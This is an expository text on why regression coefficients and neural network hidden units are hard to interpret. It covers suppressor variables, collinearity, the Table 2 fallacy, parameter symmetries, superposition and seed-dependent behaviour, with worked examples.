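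Mizrahi and Jozinović (2024), in *Modeling the Asymptotic Behavior of Higher-Order Aftershocks with Deep Learning*, used a neural network to speed up ETAS while keeping its formula. Aftershocks can trigger further aftershocks, and forecasters normally estimate the total by simulating thousands of possible sequences. The researchers trained a network with 4,296 parameters to predict the average result of these simulations from the ETAS parameters. The network took less than a thousandth of a second and the simulations took 54 minutes on average, although the two ran on different hardware and the simulation code was not optimised for speed. The researchers also tried a linear regression because it would have been easier to interpret, but its mean squared error was about ten times the network's.

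## When a regression coefficient misleads its reader

A regression coefficient describes how the prediction changes with one input. Readers often want to learn more from it, such as whether the input is related to the outcome at all, or whether changing the input would change the outcome. The coefficient can mislead them about both, even if the analyst has fitted the model correctly and every input has a clear name.

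### Suppressor variables

Suppose that a signal $s$ fully determines the outcome, so that $y = s$, but nobody can measure the signal by itself. The first input is the signal plus noise, $x_1 = s + d$. The second input is the noise alone, $x_2 = d$, and the noise is unrelated to the signal. Subtracting the second input from the first recovers the outcome:

$$\hat{y} = 1 \cdot x_1 - 1 \cdot x_2 = (s + d) - d = s .$$

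The best weights are therefore 1 and −1, and every prediction is exactly right. The second input has as large a weight as the first, although on its own it is useless for predicting the outcome. It gets that weight because it cancels noise in the first input. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

In practice, the second input usually matches the noise only in part. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the best weights for an outcome that is either −1 or 1. The weight of $x_2$ is $-c\,\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ times the weight of $x_1$, where $c$ is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the typical sizes of that noise. If both sizes are 1 and $c$ is 0.8, the best formula subtracts 0.8 times $x_2$ from $x_1$, which cuts the share of wrong predictions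 from about 16% to about 5%. If the noise in $x_1$ were three times as large, the weight of $x_2$ would be 2.4 times the size of the weight of $x_1$, although only $x_1$ is informative about the outcome.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example in which blood pressure is an input instead of the outcome. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while blood pressure itself rises with age. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that a healthy person's blood pressure is $90 + 0.5 \times \text{age}$ and that the disease adds 20 mmHg. Solving for the disease, with 1 for ill and 0 for healthy, gives

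$$\hat{y} = 0.05 \times \text{blood pressure} - 0.025 \times \text{age} - 4.5 .$$

For a patient of 30, a blood pressure of 125 mmHg is 20 mmHg above the healthy level for that age, and the formula gives 1. For a patient of 70, 125 mmHg is the healthy level, and the formula gives 0.

The disease is equally common at every age, but a physician who saw the negative coefficient for age might conclude that it is rarer among older people. The coefficient compares patients with the same blood pressure. Among them, the older ones are less likely to be ill, because age accounts for more of their blood pressure.

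Deleting the age term would make matters worse. The predictions are now unrelated to age, but without the term, healthy older patients would get higher predictions than healthy younger ones. The same can happen with sex or race. Haufe and his co-authors point out that a hiring model with a weight on a protected attribute may be using it to predict job performance or removing its influence from another input, such as a test score. An auditor can't tell which from the weight alone.

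### Whether suppressors refute the case for linear models

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) concluded that such examples "refute the widely accepted notion" that linear models are easy to interpret. Their own example is a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A clinician who sees that sex affects the prediction may wrongly infer that the disease is more common in one sex.

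The 2026 paper gives a more general reason. The same weights can mean different things on different data, so nobody can fully interpret even a simple model without knowing how its training data arose. For example, the formula "savings equal income minus spending" also has weights of 1 and −1. If income and spending are unrelated, people who spend more do save less, and spending is not a suppressor. A reader can't tell the two cases apart from the formulas alone.

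This argument refutes the view that a coefficient measures how an input is associated with the outcome, but it doesn't show that the model's calculation is hard to follow. The model gives $x_2$ a weight of −1, so it subtracts $x_2$, and a reader who knows the weights can predict every output. Räz distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the world with it, and suppressors make only the second harder.

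*Scrutinizing XAI* separates the two questions by defining two sets of inputs. The first contains the inputs that influence the model, and the second contains those that are statistically related to the outcome. In the example with signal and noise, the first set is $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and the second is $\{x_1\}$. For a linear model, the first set is the inputs with non-zero coefficients. The paper doesn't define this set precisely for more complex models, because a direct definition is harder to give. Being able to identify the set from the coefficients is a considerable advantage of the linear model, and Haufe and colleagues concede that simple models can make some interpretations easier. For instance, a model with few inputs leaves fewer to investigate.

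The remedy is to look at the data as well as the weights. The Pattern method, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014, replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the example, the output is the signal $s$ and $x_2$ is noise uncorrelated with it, so their covariance is zero. In a least-squares regression, the residuals are uncorrelated with every input, so an input's covariance with the prediction equals its covariance with the outcome. An analyst can therefore get the same information by plotting the outcome against each input separately.

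Another approach, called whitening, transforms the inputs before fitting so that they are no longer correlated. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) compared several whitening methods on a two-input example, of which only partial regression removed the suppressor's influence.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that variables can carry information together that none of them carries alone, so looking at inputs one at a time can miss it. Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. Neither switch is correlated with the light, yet together they determine it. A covariance of zero is therefore no reason to drop an input, and reporting both the coefficient and the covariance is safer.

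### Correlated inputs

When the other inputs can partly predict an input, the variance of its coefficient grows by a factor called the variance inflation factor,

$$\mathrm{VIF}_1 = \frac{1}{1 - R_1^2} ,$$

where $R_1^2$ is again the share of the variation in $x_1$ that the other inputs predict. With two inputs whose correlation is 0.95, $R_1^2$ is $0.95^2 = 0.9025$. The variance is then about 10.3 times as large as it would be without the correlation, and the standard error, its square root, about 3.2 times.

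Suppose the clinic replaces weight with the number of years since the patient left school. Like age, this number varies by about 15 years between patients, and its correlation with age is 0.95. The standard error for age rises from 0.08 to about 0.26. If the coefficient is still 0.5, the interval of two standard errors on each side runs from −0.01 to 1.01, so the data no longer rule out a coefficient of zero. The clinic would need about ten times as many patients to bring the standard error back to 0.08.

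The two coefficients also tend to err in opposite directions. One sample of patients might give 0.9 for age and −0.4 for years since school, and another might give 0.1 and 0.4. A reader would draw different conclusions from each, but both pairs add up to 0.5. The standard error of the sum is only about 0.08, so the data determine the combined effect well but leave its division between the inputs uncertain. Predictions are also reliable for new patients with the usual relation between age and schooling, but not for someone who left school at 50.

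An analyst can respond by reporting the combined effect, merging the inputs into one, or dropping one of them. Merging is often the better choice when the inputs measure the same thing in different ways. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* discusses studies that put several such measures, such as income and education, into one regression. Reading each coefficient as the effect of what is unique to its measure is misleading, because no coefficient then represents what the measures have in common, and a reader would have to conclude that the common core of social position has no effect.

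Analysts routinely check the variance inflation factor, and a low value can give false reassurance about suppression. The factor depends only on how the inputs are related to each other, while suppression also depends on how each is related to the outcome. If two inputs have the same spread, the coefficient of the first is proportional to

$$r_1 - r_{12}\, r_2 ,$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations of the inputs with the outcome and $r_{12}$ is their correlation with each other. A variance inflation factor of 1.10, which most analysts would consider harmless, corresponds to an $r_{12}$ of about 0.30. If $r_1$ is 0.1 and $r_2$ is 0.5, the result is $0.1 - 0.15 = -0.05$. The first input is positively related to the outcome, but its coefficient is negative.

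*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), a study of how language models represent phrases such as "pick up", encountered this problem with the same factor of 1.10. The researchers calculated where a sign could reverse and flagged three analyses. They then fitted models with one input each to distinguish real effects with a reversed sign from effects too close to zero to judge. Each of the three analyses was a different kind of case.

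### Which inputs the model includes

A coefficient also depends on which other inputs are in the model. If the clinic's patients weigh 0.2 kilograms more, on average, for each year of age, then leaving weight out of the original regression changes the coefficient for age from 0.5 to

$$0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.56 .$$

Both numbers are correct. The 0.5 is the difference between patients of the same weight who are a year apart in age. The 0.56 is the difference between patients a year apart in age who also have the weight difference that usually comes with that gap.

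Adding or removing a variable can change another variable's coefficient enough to reverse its sign. Lipton mentions flu vaccination, whose association with the risk of flu can be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes indicators of vulnerability such as old age. Suppose there are 1,000 old and 1,000 young people, and vaccination halves the risk in both groups, from 20% to 10% among the old and from 4% to 2% among the young. If 80% of the old and 20% of the young are vaccinated, 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated people, so a model without age would give vaccination a positive coefficient.

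*PREPARE*, a trial of a method for assessing risk in pregnant patients with pre-eclampsia (a disorder involving high blood pressure), had a reversal of this kind. About 1.1% of deliveries under the new method were preterm with pre-eclampsia, compared with 1.4% under usual care. After the planned adjustment for differences between centres and over time, the new method was associated with a risk 1.45 times as high as usual care (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.02). Centres switched to the new method at different times, and the last three to switch had rates about four times as high as the others. Those three centres spent longer under usual care, which probably made usual care look worse in the raw figures.

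Adding every available input does not solve the problem, because the clinic's two age coefficients measure different relationships and an analyst has to decide which one is relevant. Analysts should therefore list the other inputs when they report a coefficient, and show the results with and without any input that changes its sign.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Many medical papers describe their patients in Table 1 and list regression coefficients in Table 2. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) warns against reading all of these coefficients as the same kind of causal effect.

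They imagine a study of whether infection with HIV raises the risk of stroke over the following ten years. Age and smoking might affect both infection and stroke, so the analyst includes them in a logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \, \text{HIV} + \beta_2 \, \text{smoking} + \beta_3 \, \text{age} .$$

The assumed causes form a diagram in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

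$$\text{age} \to \text{smoking} \to \text{HIV} \to \text{stroke}, \qquad \text{age} \to \text{HIV}, \qquad \text{age} \to \text{stroke}, \qquad \text{smoking} \to \text{stroke} .$$

If the diagram is right, $\beta_1$ is the total effect of HIV on the log-odds of stroke. But smoking can cause a stroke directly or by making HIV infection more likely. The regression compares people with the same HIV status, so $\beta_2$, the coefficient for smoking, leaves out the part of smoking's effect that passes through HIV. The coefficient for age leaves out even more, because the regression holds both smoking and HIV fixed.

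Now suppose that an unmeasured factor, $U$, makes people more likely both to smoke and to have a stroke. The estimate for HIV is still valid, because $U$ is related to HIV only through smoking, which the model adjusts for. The estimate for smoking is wrong, because it includes part of the effect of $U$. The estimate for age is also wrong, even though $U$ is unrelated to age. If age and $U$ both make smoking more likely, then among people who smoke equally, the older ones tend to have less of $U$. Their lower risk from $U$ makes ageing look less harmful than it is.

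| Coefficient | If the diagram is complete | If $U$ affects smoking and stroke |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | Total effect | Total effect |
| Smoking | Effect that does not pass through HIV | Biased |
| Age | Effect that passes through neither smoking nor HIV | Biased |

Epidemiologists call smoking a collider here, because two arrows point to it. The suppressor example has the same structure. Age and disease both raise blood pressure, so they become related once the model compares people with equal blood pressure.

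Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, measured the size of the problem using 2,963,888 births in California between 2007 and 2012. Their first model estimated how much pre-eclampsia raises the risk of preterm birth. It also included three secondary inputs (previous preterm birth, alcohol abuse and the mother's education) and characteristics such as age and smoking. They then fitted a separate model for each secondary input and compared the results.

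The risk ratio (the risk in one group divided by the risk in another) for previous preterm birth rose by 10% from the first model and moved outside its original confidence interval, because the first model had left out the part of the effect that passes through pre-eclampsia. For alcohol abuse, the researchers also had to add drug abuse to the model, which they had not needed for the pre-eclampsia estimate, and the risk ratio was 23% lower than in the first model. The risk ratio for education changed by less than 1%, as they expected, because education does not affect pre-eclampsia in their diagram.

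These corrections depend on the diagram being correct. Bandoli and her co-authors call one of their assumptions about drug abuse strong and perhaps unlikely. They also note that earlier pre-eclampsia may have caused the previous preterm birth, in which case that estimate would still be biased. The regression can't show which diagram is correct, because different diagrams can be consistent with the same data.

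The usual remedy is to draw a causal diagram and fit a separate model for each effect of interest. According to DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a teaching page from a website for drawing such diagrams, a reader can usually interpret at most one coefficient per model as a total effect. Education in the Californian study is an exception. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, advises against reporting the other coefficients at all. That would prevent the misreading but withhold numbers a reader needs to calculate a prediction. Researchers have been slow to adopt separate models. Gao et al. (2025) describe many studies that put all risk factors into one regression and few that choose the adjustments for each factor separately.

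### Lipton's objection

The problems so far leave the formula itself easy to follow, but Lipton argued that linear models are often harder to read in practice than textbook examples suggest. To match a deep network's accuracy, a linear model may need so many inputs that it loses simulatability, or such heavily processed inputs that it loses decomposability. A network can often use raw measurements, whose meaning is obvious.

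The number of inputs can grow quickly. A clinic with 30 measurements per patient might suspect that some effects are curved or depend on each other, and add the square of each measurement and the product of each pair. The model then has $30 + 30 + 435 = 495$ inputs.

These added inputs also change what a coefficient means. Suppose a model contains the terms $0.1 \times \text{age} + 0.004 \times \text{age}^2$. Age cannot change while its square stays the same, so neither coefficient describes a possible comparison between patients. A reader has to combine them to see that the prediction rises by about 0.50 between ages 50 and 51, and by about 0.66 between 70 and 71. Similarly, if a model includes the product of HIV and age, the coefficient for HIV alone applies only to people whose age is zero. Westreich and Greenland subtract 40 from every age so that the coefficient applies to people aged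 40.

Lipton takes his example of processed inputs from his own work on hospital records, where linear models approached a network's accuracy only by giving up decomposability. An input for such a model might be the slope of a patient's heart rate over the last twelve hours. This is less familiar than a heart rate, but an analyst wrote down its definition, and a nurse could recalculate it from the chart. That makes it much easier to interpret than a hidden unit, which has a formula but no intended meaning. The objection is stronger for inputs such as principal components or anonymous columns that a data supplier refuses to explain.

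Lipton's comparison also concerns only the inputs. A network that receives raw heart rates has readable inputs, but its hidden layers then process them. The analyst of a linear model does this processing explicitly, while the network does it during training, so it's misleading to count it against only the linear model. A linear model also doesn't always need the extra inputs, as the two-input formula for aftershocks showed. Lipton grants that linear models seem to have the better record in studying the natural world, though he knows of no theoretical reason why this must be so.

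Analysts can reduce the risk of misinterpretation by penalising the number of inputs during fitting, keeping only processed inputs they can define in a sentence, and plotting the combined effect of all terms that involve the same measurement.

### Measured variables that are poor proxies

A variable's meaning depends on how it was recorded, but its name may suggest something else. In the Californian study, "alcohol abuse" meant that a woman's hospital discharge records contained a diagnosis code for it, so the variable misses women whose drinking no doctor noted. If doctors are more likely to ask some groups of patients about alcohol than others, the coefficient partly reflects whom doctors ask.

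Even random measurement errors change a coefficient. Suppose that the clinic's patients report their own weight with errors that have a standard deviation of 10 kilograms, while their true weights have a standard deviation of 20 kilograms. If the errors are unrelated to everything else, the reported weights have a variance of $20^2 + 10^2 = 500$, of which only 400 comes from real differences in weight. If weight is also unrelated to age, the expected coefficient for weight shrinks from 0.3 to $0.3 \times 400/500 = 0.24$. If weight is related to age, the coefficient for age picks up part of the effect of weight.

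A proxy can also stop working once people know about it. Lipton gives the example of credit scores, which the American company FICO calculated with logistic regression, partly because the method is interpretable. One input was the debt ratio. A customer who owes \$2,000 on a credit limit of \$4,000 can lower this ratio from 50% to 25% by getting a limit of \$8,000. The new ratio is accurate and the model handles it correctly, but the customer is no better able to repay the debt.

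Examining the formula would not reveal any of these problems. An analyst can describe each input by how it was obtained, such as "hospital diagnosis of alcohol abuse", and compare it with a better measurement for a sample of people. The clinic, for example, could weigh a hundred of its patients. If people can manipulate an input, the analyst also has to check whether its relation to the outcome still holds once the model is in use.

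### Which failures a neural network shares

Only Lipton's objection is mainly about how hard the model is to read. Too many inputs make the calculation too long to follow, and obscure inputs make its parts hard to explain. A neural network's calculation is usually much longer. Neural networks can often avoid obscure inputs, but their hidden units are also hard to explain.

The other five failures occur when someone uses the model to learn about the world. Suppressors, correlated inputs, omitted inputs, misread causal effects and poor proxies all come from the data or from how its variables affect each other, so a network trained on the same data is exposed to all of them. The network has no table of coefficients to misread, but Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues proved for their two-input example that several popular methods for explaining a network's predictions also assign importance to suppressors.

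The difference is in how hard it is to detect the problem. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, describe a case with three inputs, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$. The outcome depends only on whether the two signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign, so $x_3$ is again pure noise. The best prediction is the sign of

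$$(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) .$$

A network that learned this rule would have to use $x_3$, just as a regression would in the simpler example. But the slope of this expression with respect to $x_3$ is $x_1 - x_2 - 2x_3$, which changes from case to case. It is 2 when the inputs are 3, 1 and 0, and −2 when they are 1, 3 and 0. In a regression, the suppressor has a single weight, which an analyst can compare with the data once. For the network, Gjølbye and his co-authors repeat the covariance check around each case, which requires enough training data close to that case.

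## Why the internal variables of a network have no fixed meaning

The inputs to a regression keep the meaning they had when someone recorded them, even if a reader misinterprets a coefficient. The hidden units of a neural network are not recorded measurements, so they have no such meaning. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand and shows why hidden units are hard to name.

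### A network with two hidden units

Suppose that both inputs are positive and the network is

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 .$$

The activations of the hidden units are $h_1$ and $h_2$, and $\max(0, z)$ is the operation written earlier as $[z]_+$. Because the inputs are positive, $h_1$ is always their sum. The value of $h_2$ is zero unless $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, when it equals $x_1 - x_2$.

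| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

When $x_1$ is below $x_2$, the prediction is $x_1 + x_2$, so a small increase in $x_1$ raises $y$ by the same amount. When $x_1$ is above $x_2$, the increase raises both activations equally and the two changes cancel, so the prediction stays at $2x_2$.

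The input $x_1$ therefore has no single effect. A linear regression fitted to this network's predictions, using inputs spread evenly between zero and some maximum, would give $x_1$ a coefficient of 0.5. That is a correct average, but the effect of a small change in $x_1$ is 1 on one side of the line and 0 on the other.

This network adds $x_2$ to the smaller of the two inputs. This short description leaves out both hidden units, so someone can understand what a network computes without having names for its parts.

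### Different weights, same predictions

Swapping the two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the predictions. A layer of 50 units has $50!$ orderings, about $3 \times 10^{64}$. The aftershock network has six such layers, so there are about $10^{387}$ ways to write the same model.

The weights can also change in size. If the incoming weights of the first unit are 10 instead of 1, its activation is ten times as large, and an outgoing weight of 0.1 instead of 1 cancels the difference:

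$$y = 0.1 \times \max(0,\, 10x_1 + 10x_2) - \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) .$$

Any positive number would work in place of 10. The change is like recording weight in grams instead of kilograms, which also changes a coefficient but not the predictions. Unlike weight, whose unit is given in the clinic's records, $h_1$ has no recorded unit.

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) calls two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input in a stated range. That range matters. For positive inputs, the following network is also equivalent to the original:

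$$g_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_2), \qquad g_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = g_1 - g_2 .$$

For inputs of 1 and 3 it gives $6 - 2 = 4$, and for 5 and 3 it gives $6 - 0 = 6$, as before. No reordering or rescaling of the units turns one network into the other, because $h_2$ is active only when $x_1$ is the larger input and $g_2$ only when $x_1$ is the smaller. One analyst might call $h_2$ "excess of $x_1$" and another might call $g_2$ "shortage of $x_1$", and both would be describing a correct network for the same function.

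*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions that rule out such cases, so that a network's function determines its parameters, apart from reordering and rescaling. The small network can't satisfy these conditions on positive inputs, because $h_1$ never switches off there and the predictions don't show the line where it would. According to *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026), even if two networks agree on every possible input, reordering, rescaling and sign changes may not be enough to match their parameters. Extra units add freedom, since a network can contain duplicates that split one unit's contribution or groups of units that cancel each other.

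Least squares does not have this freedom when no input duplicates the others. The clinic's coefficient for age belongs to the "age" column wherever that column is in the table.

Averaging two models shows the difference. The average of two regression formulas predicts the average of their predictions. But averaging the small network with a copy whose units are swapped gives both units the incoming weights 1 and 0, and both outgoing weights become $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$. The averaged network therefore predicts zero for every input, even though the two original networks behave identically.

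*On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) lists the lack of a unique solution among the things that make deep networks less transparent. This is a mild problem when networks differ only in the order and scale of their units, because anyone who finds the right matching can undo those differences. It is more serious for networks such as the pair with $h_2$ and $g_2$, because their units do different things.

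### Why training does not name the units

The fitting procedure has no information about what a hidden unit should mean. For the one-layer network introduced at the start, the slope of the squared error $S$ with respect to unit $j$'s weight for the first input is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial w_{j1}} = -2\, a_j \sum_{i:\, h_{ij} > 0} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)\, x_{i1} .$$

The sum covers the patients for whom unit $j$ is active. Training changes the weight in proportion to this slope, which depends on the prediction errors, the input and the sign of the outgoing weight. No term compares the unit's activation with a recorded quantity such as kidney function, because the data have no column for the value the unit should have. Any set of units that gives the same predictions gives the same error.

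Random starting values partly determine what each unit ends up computing. If two units had the same sign and started with the same weights and bias, every training step would change them identically and they would remain copies. Practitioners avoid this by choosing the starting values at random, and a different set of values can change which unit computes what.

In a small example from Theiss and colleagues, a network has to learn when exactly one of two switches is up. Training two-unit networks from random starts produced six different solutions. These fell into two families, which gave the same outputs for the four possible switch settings but computed different functions for inputs between those settings.

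### Units that respond to unrelated things

Units in trained networks often respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and researchers call such units polysemantic. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) mentions a unit in an image network that responds strongly to parts of both cats and cars. When that unit is active, a reader can't tell whether the image contains a cat or a car without looking at other units.

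One explanation is that networks represent each feature, or learned pattern, across several units instead of assigning it to one. A feature often corresponds to a direction, meaning that it raises or lowers the activations of many units in fixed proportions.

In the small network, a change of direction mixes the meanings of the inputs. Before the zeros take effect, its two units compute $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, so each depends on both inputs. No information is lost, because half the sum of the two values is exactly $x_1$ and half their difference is $x_2$. The two directions are also at right angles, with one unit for each input, so the mixing is not caused by crowding. It occurs only because the units' directions differ from the input axes.

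A unit can also come to represent several features by chance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments from 2024 on networks wide enough to give every feature its own unit. Random starting weights sometimes assigned several features to the same unit anyway, and training kept them there.

The explanation that has received the most attention is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has hidden units by giving them overlapping directions. According to Shi and colleagues, researchers haven't measured how much superposition and the other causes each contribute in trained models.

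Researchers can also easily see a meaning in a unit that isn't there. They usually name a unit by looking at the examples that activate it most. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and others, who did the same for random directions and found coherent patterns about as often as for trained units. A convincing set of examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the pattern people see in them.

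### Three features in two units

The modern account of superposition comes from toy models that Elhage and others published in 2022. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer hidden units and then reconstruct the list. Because they chose the features themselves, they could see how the hidden units represented each one.

The simplest interesting case has three features and two hidden units. The features' directions point away from each other at angles of 120 degrees, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel. If the feature values are $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the activations are

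$$u_1 = f_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} f_2 - \tfrac{1}{2} f_3, \qquad u_2 = \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\,(f_2 - f_3) .$$

These units can have negative activations. Neither unit has a meaning of its own. The first responds to all three features, and the second rises with one feature and falls with another.

To recover a feature, the network computes how far the pair $(u_1, u_2)$ extends along that feature's direction and replaces a negative result with zero. For the second feature, this gives $\max(0,\, -\tfrac{1}{2} u_1 + \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} u_2)$.

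| True values of $f_1, f_2, f_3$ | $u_1, u_2$ | Recovered values |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0.43 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, it is recovered exactly, and the other two directions give readings of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, which become zero. When two features are equally active, each reduces the other's reading by half, an effect called interference. A feature at half strength gives a reading of zero when another is at full strength. If all three are equally active, the activations are the same as when none is, so no method can tell the two cases apart from the activations.

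How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If three features are each active 1% of the time, independently of one another, two or more are active in only about 1% of the cases where at least one is. If each is active half the time, the share is 57%.

A still smaller case shows why training can favour sharing. Suppose two features, each either 0 or 1, share one unit whose activation is $f_1 - f_2$. A positive activation indicates the first feature and a negative one the second, so the reconstruction fails only when both are present. If each is present independently with probability $p$, the average squared error is $2p^2$. If the unit represents only one feature and the other is always predicted to be zero, the error is $p$. At $p = 0.01$, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002, a factor of 50.

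This arrangement can also make a feature hard to detect with a linear test, so a poor result doesn't mean the feature is absent. Shi and colleagues show that a linear formula can recover at most half of either feature's variance from the shared unit, however rare the features are, but a method that treats positive and negative activations differently recovers nearly all of it.

In a larger layer, features can overlap less. If $d$ features of equal length share $m$ units, at least one pair must have an overlap of

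$$\sqrt{\frac{d - m}{m(d - 1)}}$$

or more, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same line. For three features in two units this gives 0.5, exactly the overlap above. For 1,000 features in 100 units, it gives about 0.09. Each pair can then interfere only slightly, but many small contributions can add up when many features are active.

### What later work confirms and disputes

Later experiments confirm that superposition occurs under controlled conditions and that the arrangement of features depends on the random starting weights. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy models that had 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 hidden units. The models in each pair differed only in their starting weights. They represented many of the same features but arranged them differently across their hidden units. Even with the best matching of units, the correlation between the two arrangements was below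 0.5 for almost every unit.

Superposition may also help explain why tiny, deliberate changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. Such a change can activate many overlapping directions at once, so normally negligible interference adds up. Elhage and others found that vulnerability to these changes more than tripled in their toy models as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Stevinson and others in which none of 1,000 attacks succeeded once the network had as many dimensions as classes. They conclude that superposition can cause this weakness in controlled models, but that its role in ordinary deep networks remains unresolved.

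It is less clear how well the toy models describe large networks. Researchers don't know the true features of a language model in advance, so they can't check a reconstruction against them. The simplest version of the theory, in which each feature has one direction, also doesn't fit every concept. Shi and colleagues cite studies that found quantities arranged along curves in a language model's activations, and concepts that take up several dimensions. Nobody knows how common such exceptions are.

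### Equal scores, different behaviour

Networks with different units often behave differently too, so the difference can matter even to a user who needs only predictions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training data and test score don't determine which of several models training will produce, and those models can behave differently in use.

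*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six speech recognition models trained on 460 hours of speech with different random seeds, the numbers that fix all the random choices in training. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on familiar recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The difference was larger on Common Voice partly because those recordings are harder, which leaves more room for models to differ. But the spread was also larger relative to the average error, at 18.6% on Common Voice and 4.7% on difficult recordings of the familiar kind. A larger model trained with three seeds showed the same pattern, with ranges of 0.06 points on familiar recordings and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

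Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) designed the task themselves in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, so they could identify more precisely what had gone differently. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network used in chatbots, to judge whether strings of parentheses were balanced. Two rules always gave the same answer on the training data. One required equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also required them to nest properly. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

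The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but don't nest. One group of models accepted nearly all of them and another rejected most. A third, smaller group classified these strings by whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis, a rule these models did not follow on familiar strings. Models with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while models with two or three layers could learn either the nesting rule or the equal-numbers rule, depending on other training settings and the random seed.

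Li and colleagues also examined the models' attention heads, the components that determine how much the network draws on each symbol in the string. Some heads consistently tracked where the nesting rule was violated, and models that contained them usually followed that rule on new strings. But when the researchers disabled heads, they found that some types had been making the models less likely to follow the rule. A head can therefore be correctly labeled as tracking nesting and still push the prediction away from the nesting rule.

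Networks can still differ on familiar data. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), pairs of networks with different training histories reached average accuracies of 98.6% and 98.5%, but gave different answers in 2.74% of cases. Two networks with those error rates could disagree in at most 2.9% of cases. If all three figures come from the same test cases, the networks shared no more than about an eighth of their mistakes.

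The size of the differences depends on what researchers measure. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a standard deviation in accuracy of only 0.1% across 50 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In its own experiments with ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8% for certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof shows that no small change would alter the prediction. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different networks and tasks. The paper also cites a 2023 finding that seeds with better results on one test set did no better on average on another. Small differences in test scores are therefore often noise, and choosing the seed with the highest score doesn't reliably produce a better network.

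Regression has a version of this problem when inputs are strongly correlated, as age and years since leaving school were in the clinic's data. But the analyst can see from the large standard errors that the data don't separate the effects of the two inputs. A network's weights come with no such indication, so an analyst usually has to train several networks and compare them on new kinds of data.

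### Evidence that separate networks learn similar features

Despite these differences, networks may have much in common. *Convergent Learning* (2015) tested whether the units of one network could be reordered to match another's one to one. It also tried to predict each unit from a few units in the other network, and the results suggested that small groups of units might correspond.

Later studies found much wider similarities. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists resemblances between networks with different random starting values, sizes and designs, and even between image networks and language models. The resemblance tends to grow as the networks become larger and more accurate. In 2024, Huh and others proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

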